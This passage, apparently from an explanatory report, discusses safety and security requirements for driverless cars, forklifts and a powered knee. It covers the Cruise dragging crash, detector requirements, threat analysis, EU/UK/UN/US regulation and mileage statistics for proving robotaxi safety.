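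- **Impact:** The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h), and the software recorded a side impact, although she was in front.
- **1.78 seconds after:** The car stopped.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.
- **5.8 seconds after:** A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a stop, which took another three seconds.

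The software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact like this one, but it classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over. Just before the collision, the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had an obstructed view and could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, which made things worse.

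Cruise had designed the software to treat anything the car hit as a vulnerable person, unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large object. The software made no similar worst-case assumption about where that person was.

The missing requirement could therefore read: "After contact with anything that may be a person, the car must stay still until a human has checked that nobody is under it or against it." More accurate impact detection would have made the dragging less likely, but this requirement on outcome would limit the harm even when detection was wrong.

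Koopman similarly argues that the car should have needed at least remote approval before it moved. It waited only about a twentieth of a second before starting to pull over. Remote staff connected within five seconds, and one saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood", but the car was already moving. Waiting for approval is also risky, because a stationary car can block a fire engine or be hit by other traffic, so the requirement should set a time limit for the answer.

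The investigators were more lenient about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. The conclusion about the robotaxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the software had about two seconds after the Nissan's collision before it was too late for braking to help. Koopman adds that the robotaxi had accelerated while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

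Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and staff described this kind of scenario as an "insane hypothetical". But a team could foresee that somebody might end up under a car after a collision, which is specific enough for the requirement, even if nobody could have been expected to list the exact sequence of events.

### Writing requirements for a learned detector

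A testable requirement for the forklift's camera system might contain the following limits, with invented figures:

- **Range:** Detect a person at least 5 metres away. At 3 metres a second, with half a second's delay and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the truck needs 3 × 0.5 + 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 3.75 metres to stop. The rest is margin. Gentle braking also helps to keep the crate on the forks.
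- **Object types:** Include people who are standing, crouching, lying down, using a wheelchair or partly hidden by a load.
- **Light:** Work in everything from the dimmest aisle to direct sun through a loading door.
- **Misses by severity:** At full speed, where a collision could kill, miss at most one person in two million. At a crawl, where a bruise is more likely, miss at most one in 20,000.
- **Outside these limits:** Slow to a crawl and warn the driver.

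The miss rates should apply to each group of people separately. Suppose a test contains 99,000 encounters with people standing up and 1,000 with people crouching. If the detector misses one in 10,000 of the first group and one in 20 of the second, that is about 60 misses in all. Its overall detection rate is then 99.94%, which doesn't reveal the much higher miss rate for crouching workers.

Separate limits require more evidence. Even if the detector missed none of the 1,000 crouching workers, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than about one in 333. Rare groups seldom appear in ordinary recordings, so testers have to stage encounters with them.

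An average can also make a limit too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how sensor noise affects AI models that plan a car's path. A single noise limit set across all scenarios together was stricter than necessary in four of the six. The paper also notes that two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average error in the planned path while one causes severe errors more often. It proposes a noise limit for each scenario and a separate cap on the rate of severe errors. However, to use different limits on the road, the car has to recognise which scenario it is in, and it can also get that wrong.

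### Searching for situations nobody has listed

Teams can build lists of situations more systematically than by brainstorming. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) defines 21 driving behaviours and combines them with operating conditions to generate families of test situations. A team can then calculate how much of the list its tests cover, which would reveal, for example, that nobody had tested a particular behaviour in rain. But the score measures coverage of the list only, so a team could reach 100% and still have missed a behaviour that isn't among the 21.

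*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate the search for hazardous situations. AI agents write descriptions of test layouts, such as a cluttered room or a narrow passage, and a simulator runs the navigation software in each one. If the software breaks a safety limit, the system flags the layout as a previously unknown hazardous situation. The agents can also work from rules in plain language, such as keeping away from tables. The layouts use a simplified grid instead of detailed images, so the method is better suited to finding navigation errors than cases where a camera fails to recognise a worker.

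Simulation has not removed the need for real-world trials. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing. The negative result is more credible because a car-parts supplier, which would presumably benefit from less testing, funded the work.

Since some situations will remain unknown, the requirements also need a default for objects that the software cannot identify. Uber's software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Cruise's software braked for an unidentified object because it might be a person, which reduced the impact speed slightly. The safer default causes more false stops, which are less harmful for a forklift in an aisle than for a car on a motorway.

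The standard requires a process for monitoring the system in use after its release. For the forklift, that process should include near misses. If a worker has to jump clear of a truck that didn't brake, the maker can learn of a new hazardous situation without anyone being hurt, but only if the warehouse has a simple way to report it.

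## Separating security requirements from safety requirements

In all the accidents described so far, nobody was trying to make the machine fail. Requirements for faults and performance limitations are based on the assumption that dangerous situations arise by chance. They may not protect against someone trying to stop the forklift from detecting a person or make the car run a stop sign.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, the environment or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. AI security is the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operation. A secure system protects confidential information, prevents tampering and remains available. The Harvard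 review's phrase "external threats" is less exact, because it could include fog around a car, which is not an attack, and exclude an attack by a dishonest employee.

The main example is a message that might change on its way to the receiver. In the forklift, the camera's computer might send "person ahead, 8 metres" to the brake controller, and electrical noise might turn the 8 into a 9. To catch such errors, the sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.

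A checksum doesn't stop someone who changes the message on purpose, because they can calculate a new checksum to match. The sender then needs a keyed code, which also depends on a secret key that only the sender and receiver have:

checksum = CRC(m)
keyed code = MAC(m, k)

Here m is the message and k is the key. Good security does not guarantee safety, even though the keyed code also catches accidental changes. If the camera's model had missed the worker, the brake controller would have received an authentic message that the aisle was empty.

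### How the two kinds of requirement differ

| | Safety requirement | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Faults, performance limitations, honest mistakes | Deliberate interference |
| **Likelihood** | Failure rates, and how often each situation occurs | The time, skill and access an attacker needs |
| **What it protects** | People, property and surroundings | The machine's software, data and controls |
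| **How fast the answer ages** | Slowly, unless the machine or its surroundings change | Quickly, because one discovery can overturn it |
| **Response to a problem** | Enter a safe state | Contain the attack, keep evidence, fix every machine with the same weakness |
| **Who signs off** | Product safety assessors | Security assessors, often under separate rules |

**Likelihood** is the biggest difference. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain that safety engineers can usually work with probabilities, while security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case. In simplified form:

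safety risk = Σ p(x) × L(x)
security risk = the largest L(x) that an attacker can bring about

A safety requirement can weight the harm in each situation by how often that situation occurs in normal use. This doesn't work for security, because a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. For example, suppose a forklift's detector is allowed to miss one person in two million. Anyone who learned what that one case looked like could recreate it at will, and the low miss rate would offer no protection.

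Every machine would count as unsafe under a literal reading of the worst-case formula, because somebody with enough time and tools can sabotage anything. Security engineers therefore estimate how much effort each attack would take and concentrate on the easier ones.

Security and safety requirements can overlap in what they protect. If an attacker disables a car's brakes, the security failure is also a safety failure. But someone who copies the training data for a warehouse forklift's AI has broken its security without endangering anybody in the warehouse.

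Safety evidence and security evidence age differently. A stopping distance measured today will still be right next year if the brakes, load and floor are the same. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) notes that threat analyses for vehicles need continual updates, which require scarce expertise. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, has separate principles for regular security updates and for monitoring how a system behaves.

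Safety and security can require different responses to a problem because an attacker may want the machine to enter its safe state. Stationary forklifts in a warehouse endanger nobody, but a blackmailer would want them stopped. The security requirement therefore has to cover how the forklifts return to service and how investigators can find out what happened.

Security sign-off is often separate from safety sign-off because rules written for accidents don't reliably make companies think about attackers. US medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but as Qi and colleagues point out, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to issue cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress passed cybersecurity legislation in 2022.

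### Hazard analysis and threat analysis

Carmakers analyze safety and security requirements separately. In a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, they rate each dangerous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver or others could still avoid harm. The analysis produces a safety integrity level and a safety goal.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, uses a threat analysis instead. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) gives its steps, which for a car at a stop sign might look like this:

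1. **Damage scenario:** The car enters the junction without stopping.
2. **Threat scenario:** Somebody deliberately interferes with what the car perceives.
3. **Attack path:** The team works out what that person would have to do, and in what order.
4. **Feasibility:** The team rates how easy that would be.
5. **Impact:** The team rates the consequences for safety, finances, operation and privacy.
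6. **Risk value:** The team combines feasibility and impact, then decides what to do about the risk.

The safety part of the impact rating in a security analysis uses criteria from ISO 26262, so analysts can give a crash the same severity in both the security and safety analyses. They cannot reuse the safety analysis's rating for how often a situation occurs, because an attacker can wait for the worst moment.

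An attack's feasibility rating depends partly on the rating method and on the team's assumptions. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines the three rating methods that ISO/SAE 21434 gives as examples. Two of them rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as "very low", whatever the design. The third can give the same attack any of the four ratings, depending on what the team assumes about the attacker. A forklift left unattended every night is easy to reach, so its maker should not rely on a "very low" rating that comes only from the method.

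In factories, IEC 61508 covers functional safety and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Both use levels from 1 to 4, so the levels are easy to confuse. A safety integrity level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. A security level describes what the system should withstand, from casual or accidental violations at level 1 to attacks by skilled, well-funded and highly motivated people at level 4. A braking function at safety integrity level 3 could therefore have no protection against tampering. The draft European standard prEN 50742, described in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, is meant to help safety engineers include corruption of software and data in their usual risk assessment, and it refers to parts of IEC 62443.

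In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) run a hazard analysis and a threat analysis side by side, using the same description of a car's perception software. They apply both to five weaknesses of neural networks. One is that a network can report something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They consider this a fairly minor safety problem, partly because a driver might regain control, but a more serious security problem because an attacker could provoke it.

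Their tables also show how easily the two analyses get mixed up. The threat analysis rates failures on unfamiliar objects as moderately feasible because such objects are rare, but feasibility should reflect how much effort an attack takes, and rarity only affects how likely a failure is to happen by accident. The hazard analysis also includes deliberately crafted inputs. A team that uses one worksheet for both analyses should record the likelihood of accidental failure and the effort an attack takes in separate columns.

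Another joint method extends Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Analysts using STPA identify which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, such as releasing a forklift's brakes while someone is in front of it. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes how William Young and Leveson extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. Analysts still look for the same dangerous commands, but they include attackers among the possible causes. The review also covers a method by Pereira and colleagues that compares safety and security constraints in pairs and automatically flags conflicts.

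### One stop sign, two requirements

Suppose a driverless car fails to stop at a stop sign. The cause could be mud on the sign, or somebody could have altered the sign to deceive cars. With invented figures, the requirements might read:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Dirt, glare, snow or graffiti | Deliberate alteration or removal |
| **Requirement** | Detect the sign from at least 50 metres away when up to a third of it is hidden. Miss at most one sign in 100,000. | Stop even if someone has altered or removed the sign. No single source of information may be enough to cancel the stop. |
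| **Evidence** | A large sample of real and staged signs, with separate results for each cause | Independent testers who know the design try for 30 days to defeat it |
| **Repeat the test** | After a change to the car or its operating conditions | After any such change, and whenever researchers report a relevant new weakness |

The 50 metres come from the same calculation as the forklift's detection range. At 50 kilometres an hour, with half a second's delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of about 11 metres.

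To meet the security requirement, the car could stop whenever either its camera or its map shows a stop sign, and accept map updates only if they carry a valid keyed code. This design also helps when mud or snow hides a sign. It fails at roadworks, because temporary signs aren't on the map and the car has only its camera to detect them. The car might have to crawl through every junction at roadworks, or the maker might have to exclude roadworks from the operating conditions.

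Graffiti is a safety concern, even though somebody painted it on purpose, because the painter was probably not thinking about cars. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be one that the detector handles especially badly. However, an attacker could produce the same pixels, and the car could not tell the difference. Intent affects how the team estimates likelihood and what it tests, but the car has to stop whether or not the pattern is an attack.

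*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against the sign recognition in commercial cars and found that success did not generalise across car models and types of sign. This makes it less likely that a single attack will work everywhere, but it also means that a maker cannot rely on a competitor's good test result as evidence about its own cars.

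### A wireless link to a powered knee

A powered knee might have a wireless link so a clinician can adjust how strongly it bends. The safety requirement could be: "If the connection drops or a message arrives damaged, the knee keeps its last valid settings and goes on supporting the wearer. It never applies a new setting in the middle of a step." The security requirement could be: "The knee accepts settings only from devices that the wearer or clinic has approved, and records every change."

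The prosthetic knee should also reject any setting outside the range that is safe for its wearer, even when the message is authentic. This limit belongs in both the security and the safety requirements because it would protect the wearer from someone using a stolen tablet as well as from a clinician's typing error.

Prosthesis makers could borrow a similar rule from the EU's Machinery Regulation, under which a failed or faulty connection in a wireless control must not lead to a hazardous situation.

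### Two recalls without an injury

In July 2015, security researchers showed publicly that they could remotely control systems in vehicles made by Fiat Chrysler. The company recalled about 1.4 million Jeep, Dodge, Ram and Chrysler vehicles, although NHTSA (2015), the US road safety regulator, recorded no crashes or injuries.

FCA US (2015), the group's American company, gave the regulator a chronology that reads like a safety argument. It said that many of the vehicles had been on the road for up to three years, that it had received no complaints related to the problem, and that it knew of no unlawful remote access outside the demonstration. It added that the mobile network route into the cars was already closed, which had removed all known long-range risk. The regulator still asked for a safety recall on 21 July. Two days later, a company committee decided that the vulnerability was not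 a "Defect". But FCA's letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, said that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". This is probably standard legal wording.

Three years without an incident would be useful evidence about a brake hose, but it is much weaker evidence about an attack that nobody had yet demonstrated, because the risk changed when people learned that the attack was possible. Recall forms were also designed for ordinary faults. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017) gives the estimated share of vehicles with the defect as "1 %". A percentage makes sense for a batch of badly welded brackets, but vehicles with the same software would presumably all have the same weakness.

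Closing the network route protected the whole fleet at once, but updating the vehicles took much longer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about three quarters of them had received the remedy by April 2016, nine months after the recall. By July 2017, 98.6% had received it, and about 19,000 vehicles were still without it.

The second case concerns pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical. According to The Washington Times (2017), the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims about weaknesses in St. Jude's devices in August 2016, while it was betting against the company's shares. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation. A year later the FDA warned that someone could exploit weaknesses in the pacemakers to drain the battery or change the pacing. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reports that the FDA approved a software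 update on 23 August 2017 and treated it as a recall.

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017) reported that 465,000 affected pacemakers had been implanted in the United States, with no known harm. The update took about three minutes but required a visit to a health care provider. The FDA recommended that doctors and patients discuss the update's risks and benefits at the next regular appointment, and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

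A carmaker can reasonably try to update every vehicle, but updating an implant that keeps someone's heart beating is itself risky. A powered knee is in between, because the wearer can sit down during an update but will depend on the new software as soon as they stand up.

### Where the requirements conflict

A car's doors should unlock after a crash so that rescuers can reach the people inside, but otherwise stay locked to keep out thieves. These requirements conflict when the crash signal is false, either because a sensor is broken or because somebody has faked the signal.

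Engineers can narrow the conflict by having the doors unlock only when the crash sensors report a collision and the message has a valid keyed code. But a crash may also damage the electronics that check the code. If a crash makes the check impossible, the doors should unlock, because a trapped passenger is worse than a stolen car. A robotaxi can keep them locked if its seat sensors show that it is empty.

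Updates cause a harder conflict. A security team wants to fix a known weakness within days, before anyone exploits it, but a safety team wants to verify every change to a safety function, which can take months. If the fix requires retraining the forklift's detector, a rushed patch might close the weakness but make it worse at detecting crouching people.

Three preparations help:

- **Keep connected software away from braking.** If the wireless module cannot change the braking software, most patches won't require new braking tests.
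- **Agree on the tests in advance.** The maker should decide before the first sale which tests a security patch must pass and how long they may take.
- **Have a temporary measure ready.** A warehouse could disconnect its trucks from the network until the patch is ready, much as closing the network route bought time in the Fiat Chrysler case. This works only if the trucks are safe without a connection.

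Learned components can also bring security and safety into conflict. Developers can train a sign detector on deliberately altered signs so that it is harder to deceive, but Lin and colleagues warn that this training may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The team should therefore repeat the tests with mud and glare afterwards. It is also a mistake to reject a cheap safeguard because a determined attacker could get around it, since Qi and colleagues point out that it may still prevent accidents.

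The two fields also treat information differently. When a forklift nearly hits someone, the maker should tell other warehouses quickly so that they can look for the same hazard. But if the maker finds a way to disable the brakes remotely, publishing the details before a fix exists could help an attacker. Qi and colleagues describe the same problem in nuclear cooperation, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because the latter could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. A forklift maker could warn customers about the danger and tell them what temporary measure to take, but withhold the technical details until the trucks are fixed.

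### What the law requires

| Law | Accidental causes | Deliberate causes | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 15** | Be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Resist unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses | The knee from August 2028, if it is high-risk |
| **Machinery Regulation** | Faults, logic errors and lost connections must not create hazards | Withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazard | The forklift, from 20 January 2027 |
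| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Not its main subject | Protect connected products and handle vulnerabilities after sale | A connected forklift, fully from 11 December 2027 |
| **UN Regulation No. 155** | Not its subject | Manage cyber risks until the last vehicle is off the road | The car, already |

The AI Act separates security requirements from safety requirements most clearly. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers errors and faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5, including training-data tampering and inputs designed to make a model fail. Both paragraphs apply only to high-risk systems, and neither sets a numerical threshold. The forklift should get similar requirements through the delegated acts planned under the Machinery Regulation.

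**The Machinery Regulation** often treats security and safety requirements together. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and makers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. But the rule on malicious attempts covers only those that create a hazard, so it would not cover stealing the forklift's data.

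The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, covers more of that gap. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main duties follow in December 2027. Where technically feasible, makers must provide security updates separately from new features, which should also make patches easier to verify. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance on when a change counts as a "substantial modification" and how long makers must support a product. The act does not cover medical devices or cars approved under EU vehicle law, which have their own security rules.

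**For cars**, the cybersecurity rules come from UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). An approval authority first checks how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then checks documents for each vehicle type and tests a vehicle, focusing on high risks. The manufacturer must continually monitor for attacks and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't set a number of days. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, the rules have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

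*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, adds that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval. The company that supplies a robotaxi's camera cannot get approval for the camera alone, so the car's manufacturer has to pass security requirements on to the supplier, for example by contract.

EU law draws the boundary between security and safety inconsistently. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note that the AI Act limits cybersecurity to problems with intentional causes, while the earlier Cybersecurity Act also includes unintentional ones. A certificate under the earlier act can count as proof that an AI system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. A company should therefore check what was tested for its certificate before it treats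 either the robustness or the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15 as met.

### Cases that fit neither side

Misuse is the hardest case for a definition based on intent. Lin and colleagues treat it as a safety problem when someone relies on a system in a foreseeable, non-hostile way and gets hurt, and as a security problem when someone deliberately exploits a weakness. A worker who tapes over a forklift's sensor fits neither description well, because he interferes with the machine on purpose but only to finish his shift.

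Qi and colleagues acknowledge a similar grey area in people who feed a system strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun. The AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also not cover a wearer who changes the settings of their own prosthetic knee. The knee's maker would do better to treat this as foreseeable misuse, since the wearer is not an attacker and may have a good reason, such as a knee that bends too slowly.

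A driver could also aim a working forklift at a colleague. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, this is neither a security failure, because nobody has attacked the truck's software, nor a safety failure, because the harm is intended. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text, treats a chatbot designed to defraud its users as a safety problem, although it too harms people by working as planned. The text argues that security concerns interference with a system, and nobody has interfered with the chatbot. As Lin and colleagues note, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 also counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

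That broad usage suits a report about every danger from AI, but it is risky in a contract. A buyer who asks for a "safe" forklift may assume this includes protection against hackers, while the supplier quotes only for braking tests. Translation makes the misunderstanding more likely. Qi and colleagues mention that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for safety and security, and German does the same with *Sicherheit*. A specification should therefore name the causes of harm it covers rather than rely on either word.

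Both groups of researchers want companies to manage safety and security together while keeping the two aims distinct. For the forklift, that could mean one list of harmful outcomes with three columns of causes: accident, misuse and attack. Each cell would need someone responsible for it. The row for "the truck hits a person" would list the crouching worker under accident, the taped sensor and the malicious driver under misuse, and software tampering under attack. Some protections would appear in more than one column. For example, braking that the driver cannot switch off can also stop a truck he has deliberately aimed at someone.

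## Judging whether a driverless vehicle is safe enough

A driverless car can meet separate requirements for braking, detection and security, and somebody still has to decide whether the whole vehicle is fit to carry passengers through a city. Regulators, companies and researchers use three main tests:

| Test | What it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Absence of unreasonable risk** | No remaining danger that society would judge unacceptable | ISO's vehicle standards, US and EU regulators, the UN |
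| **Positive risk balance** | Less harm than human drivers cause in comparable driving | A German government ethics commission, Waymo |
| **Careful and competent driver** | Driving at least as safe as a good human driver's | Britain, the UN |

A car could pass one test and fail another. Suppose it injures half as many people per mile as the average driver but rolls through red lights whenever the junction looks empty. It has a positive risk balance, but no careful driver would run those lights. US regulators would probably call this behaviour an unreasonable risk, as they did with the software that rolled through stop signs.

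A careful driver is also harder to match than an average one. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk, tired or distracted people do a tenth of all driving and crash five times as often as careful drivers, who do the rest. If careful drivers have 1 crash per million miles, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 20% fewer crashes than average would have 1.12, which is still more than a careful driver has.

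### Britain: a careful and competent driver

Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. The official statute website labels the section "Prospective", meaning it is not yet in force.

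Ministers published the draft principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the safety standard at "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, responding to emergency services and staying within the car's operating conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

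The draft contains no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives several reasons:

- Britain has no large driverless fleet, so there would be too little data for years.
- Collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording them.
- Collision figures arrive only after the cars are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them.

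Officials would instead judge the vehicle's behaviour, much as a driving examiner judges a person's. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

The department's reasons are sound for a first authorisation, but a driving test shows less about software than about a person. An examiner can assume that a learner who passes will recognise a pedestrian in almost any clothes, because people who can drive can do that, whereas a trained model might drive faultlessly for an hour and still be unable to recognise someone in a yellow jacket. The department assumes that cars that behave carefully will crash less, and only its annual monitoring can confirm this.

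Under the draft, any data on human drivers used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules, so a company could not pass by beating an average that includes drunk drivers.

### The UN rules and their status

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They also need an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring after sale and a data recorder in each vehicle.

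The rules are not yet binding. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object to the draft, Regulation 185. It will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

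A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the regulation as built around a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

Neither text would set a single way for manufacturers to measure a car against a "competent and careful" driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records proposed UN guidance that would let them build a model of a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour or combine several methods. The guidance would not presume any method to be better, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice. This flexibility is sensible while research continues, but two companies could both claim to match a careful driver and mean different things.

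### The United States: recall after the fact

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. When NHTSA, the federal regulator, published its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it expected driverless vehicles to stay mostly in testing for at least several more years. Its main power over driverless vehicles is still to seek a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

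Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list the factors in that judgment, including how useful the product is, how many people are exposed, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a better design was feasible. NHTSA normally applies the test to one feature or behaviour at a time. A fleet can therefore face a recall despite an excellent average safety record, and might avoid one despite a poor average if nobody can trace its crashes to a specific defect.

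The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, supports the global technical regulation but objects to several requirements. It points out that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, and that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful" driver. It also considers the rule that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" impossible to meet, and would prefer the regulation to test for unreasonable risk throughout.

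This would not make the test much more measurable, because "unreasonable" is also a matter of judgment. The product-testing group Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, but it wants them in order to make the comparison with a careful driver enforceable. Collision Repair Mag quotes William Wallace, director of safety advocacy at Consumer Reports, as writing that automated systems "should be evaluated as drivers, not merely as vehicle features".

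The Alliance also questions a rule that would require a car to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The rule would have mattered in the Cruise crash, where the robotaxi moved off with a pedestrian underneath. The Alliance objects that help takes a long time to arrive in some places, but a time limit and remote approval would deal with that problem better than dropping the rule.

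### How many miles would prove it

Deaths are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to compare a driverless vehicle's death rate with that of human drivers, even though this sounds like the most objective test. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much driving the comparison would need, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

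As with false braking, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. For 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must fall to 5% at the human rate:

n = ln(20) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred driverless cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to prove they were safe enough. In 2016 this seemed to rule out proving safety by driving alone.

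The largest fleet has now covered that distance. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an earlier update, at 170 million miles, it gave its pace as more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 360 million by early December.

The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, however, and Waymo's were not. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but human death rates also include crashes in which a blameless driver was hit. Each death raises the distance required:

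| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse |
|---|---|
| **0** | 275 million |
| **1** | 435 million |
| **2** | 578 million |

Counting the whole death against Waymo is somewhat harsh, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Even so, Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to settle the question of deaths by this method.

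The number of death-free miles required also varies by country. Koopman and Widen give a more recent US rate of one death per 74 million miles, which would require about 222 million miles without a death. British roads are safer, with one death per 192 million miles, so a fleet there would need about 575 million.

Showing that a fleet is better takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Let E be the number of deaths human drivers would cause over the same distance, and suppose the fleet really causes 20% fewer. The gap of 0.2E has to exceed the normal variation in the fleet's own count:

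0.2E > 1.645 × √(0.8E), so E > 54

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means about 5 billion miles. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would need far fewer miles, because a large difference is easier to detect.

These calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver whose crashes happen independently. Koopman and Widen point out that companies keep updating their software, so the early miles may have been driven by a version no longer in use. A faulty update could also cause a cluster of severe crashes across the whole fleet before anyone reversed it, a risk that millions of separate human drivers don't pose.

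### What the crash data show

Crashes that cause injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give an earlier answer. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in five areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The figures run to June 2026 and count crashes regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
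| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, those that injured cyclists 86% and those that injured motorcyclists 82%. A fleet average could hide a shift of risk from passengers to people outside the car, but these reductions suggest that Waymo's does not.

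The percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. A standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the count is about 183 against a predicted 1,024, which gives a narrower range of roughly 79% to 85%. Chance cannot plausibly explain either result, so the main question is whether the benchmark is fair.

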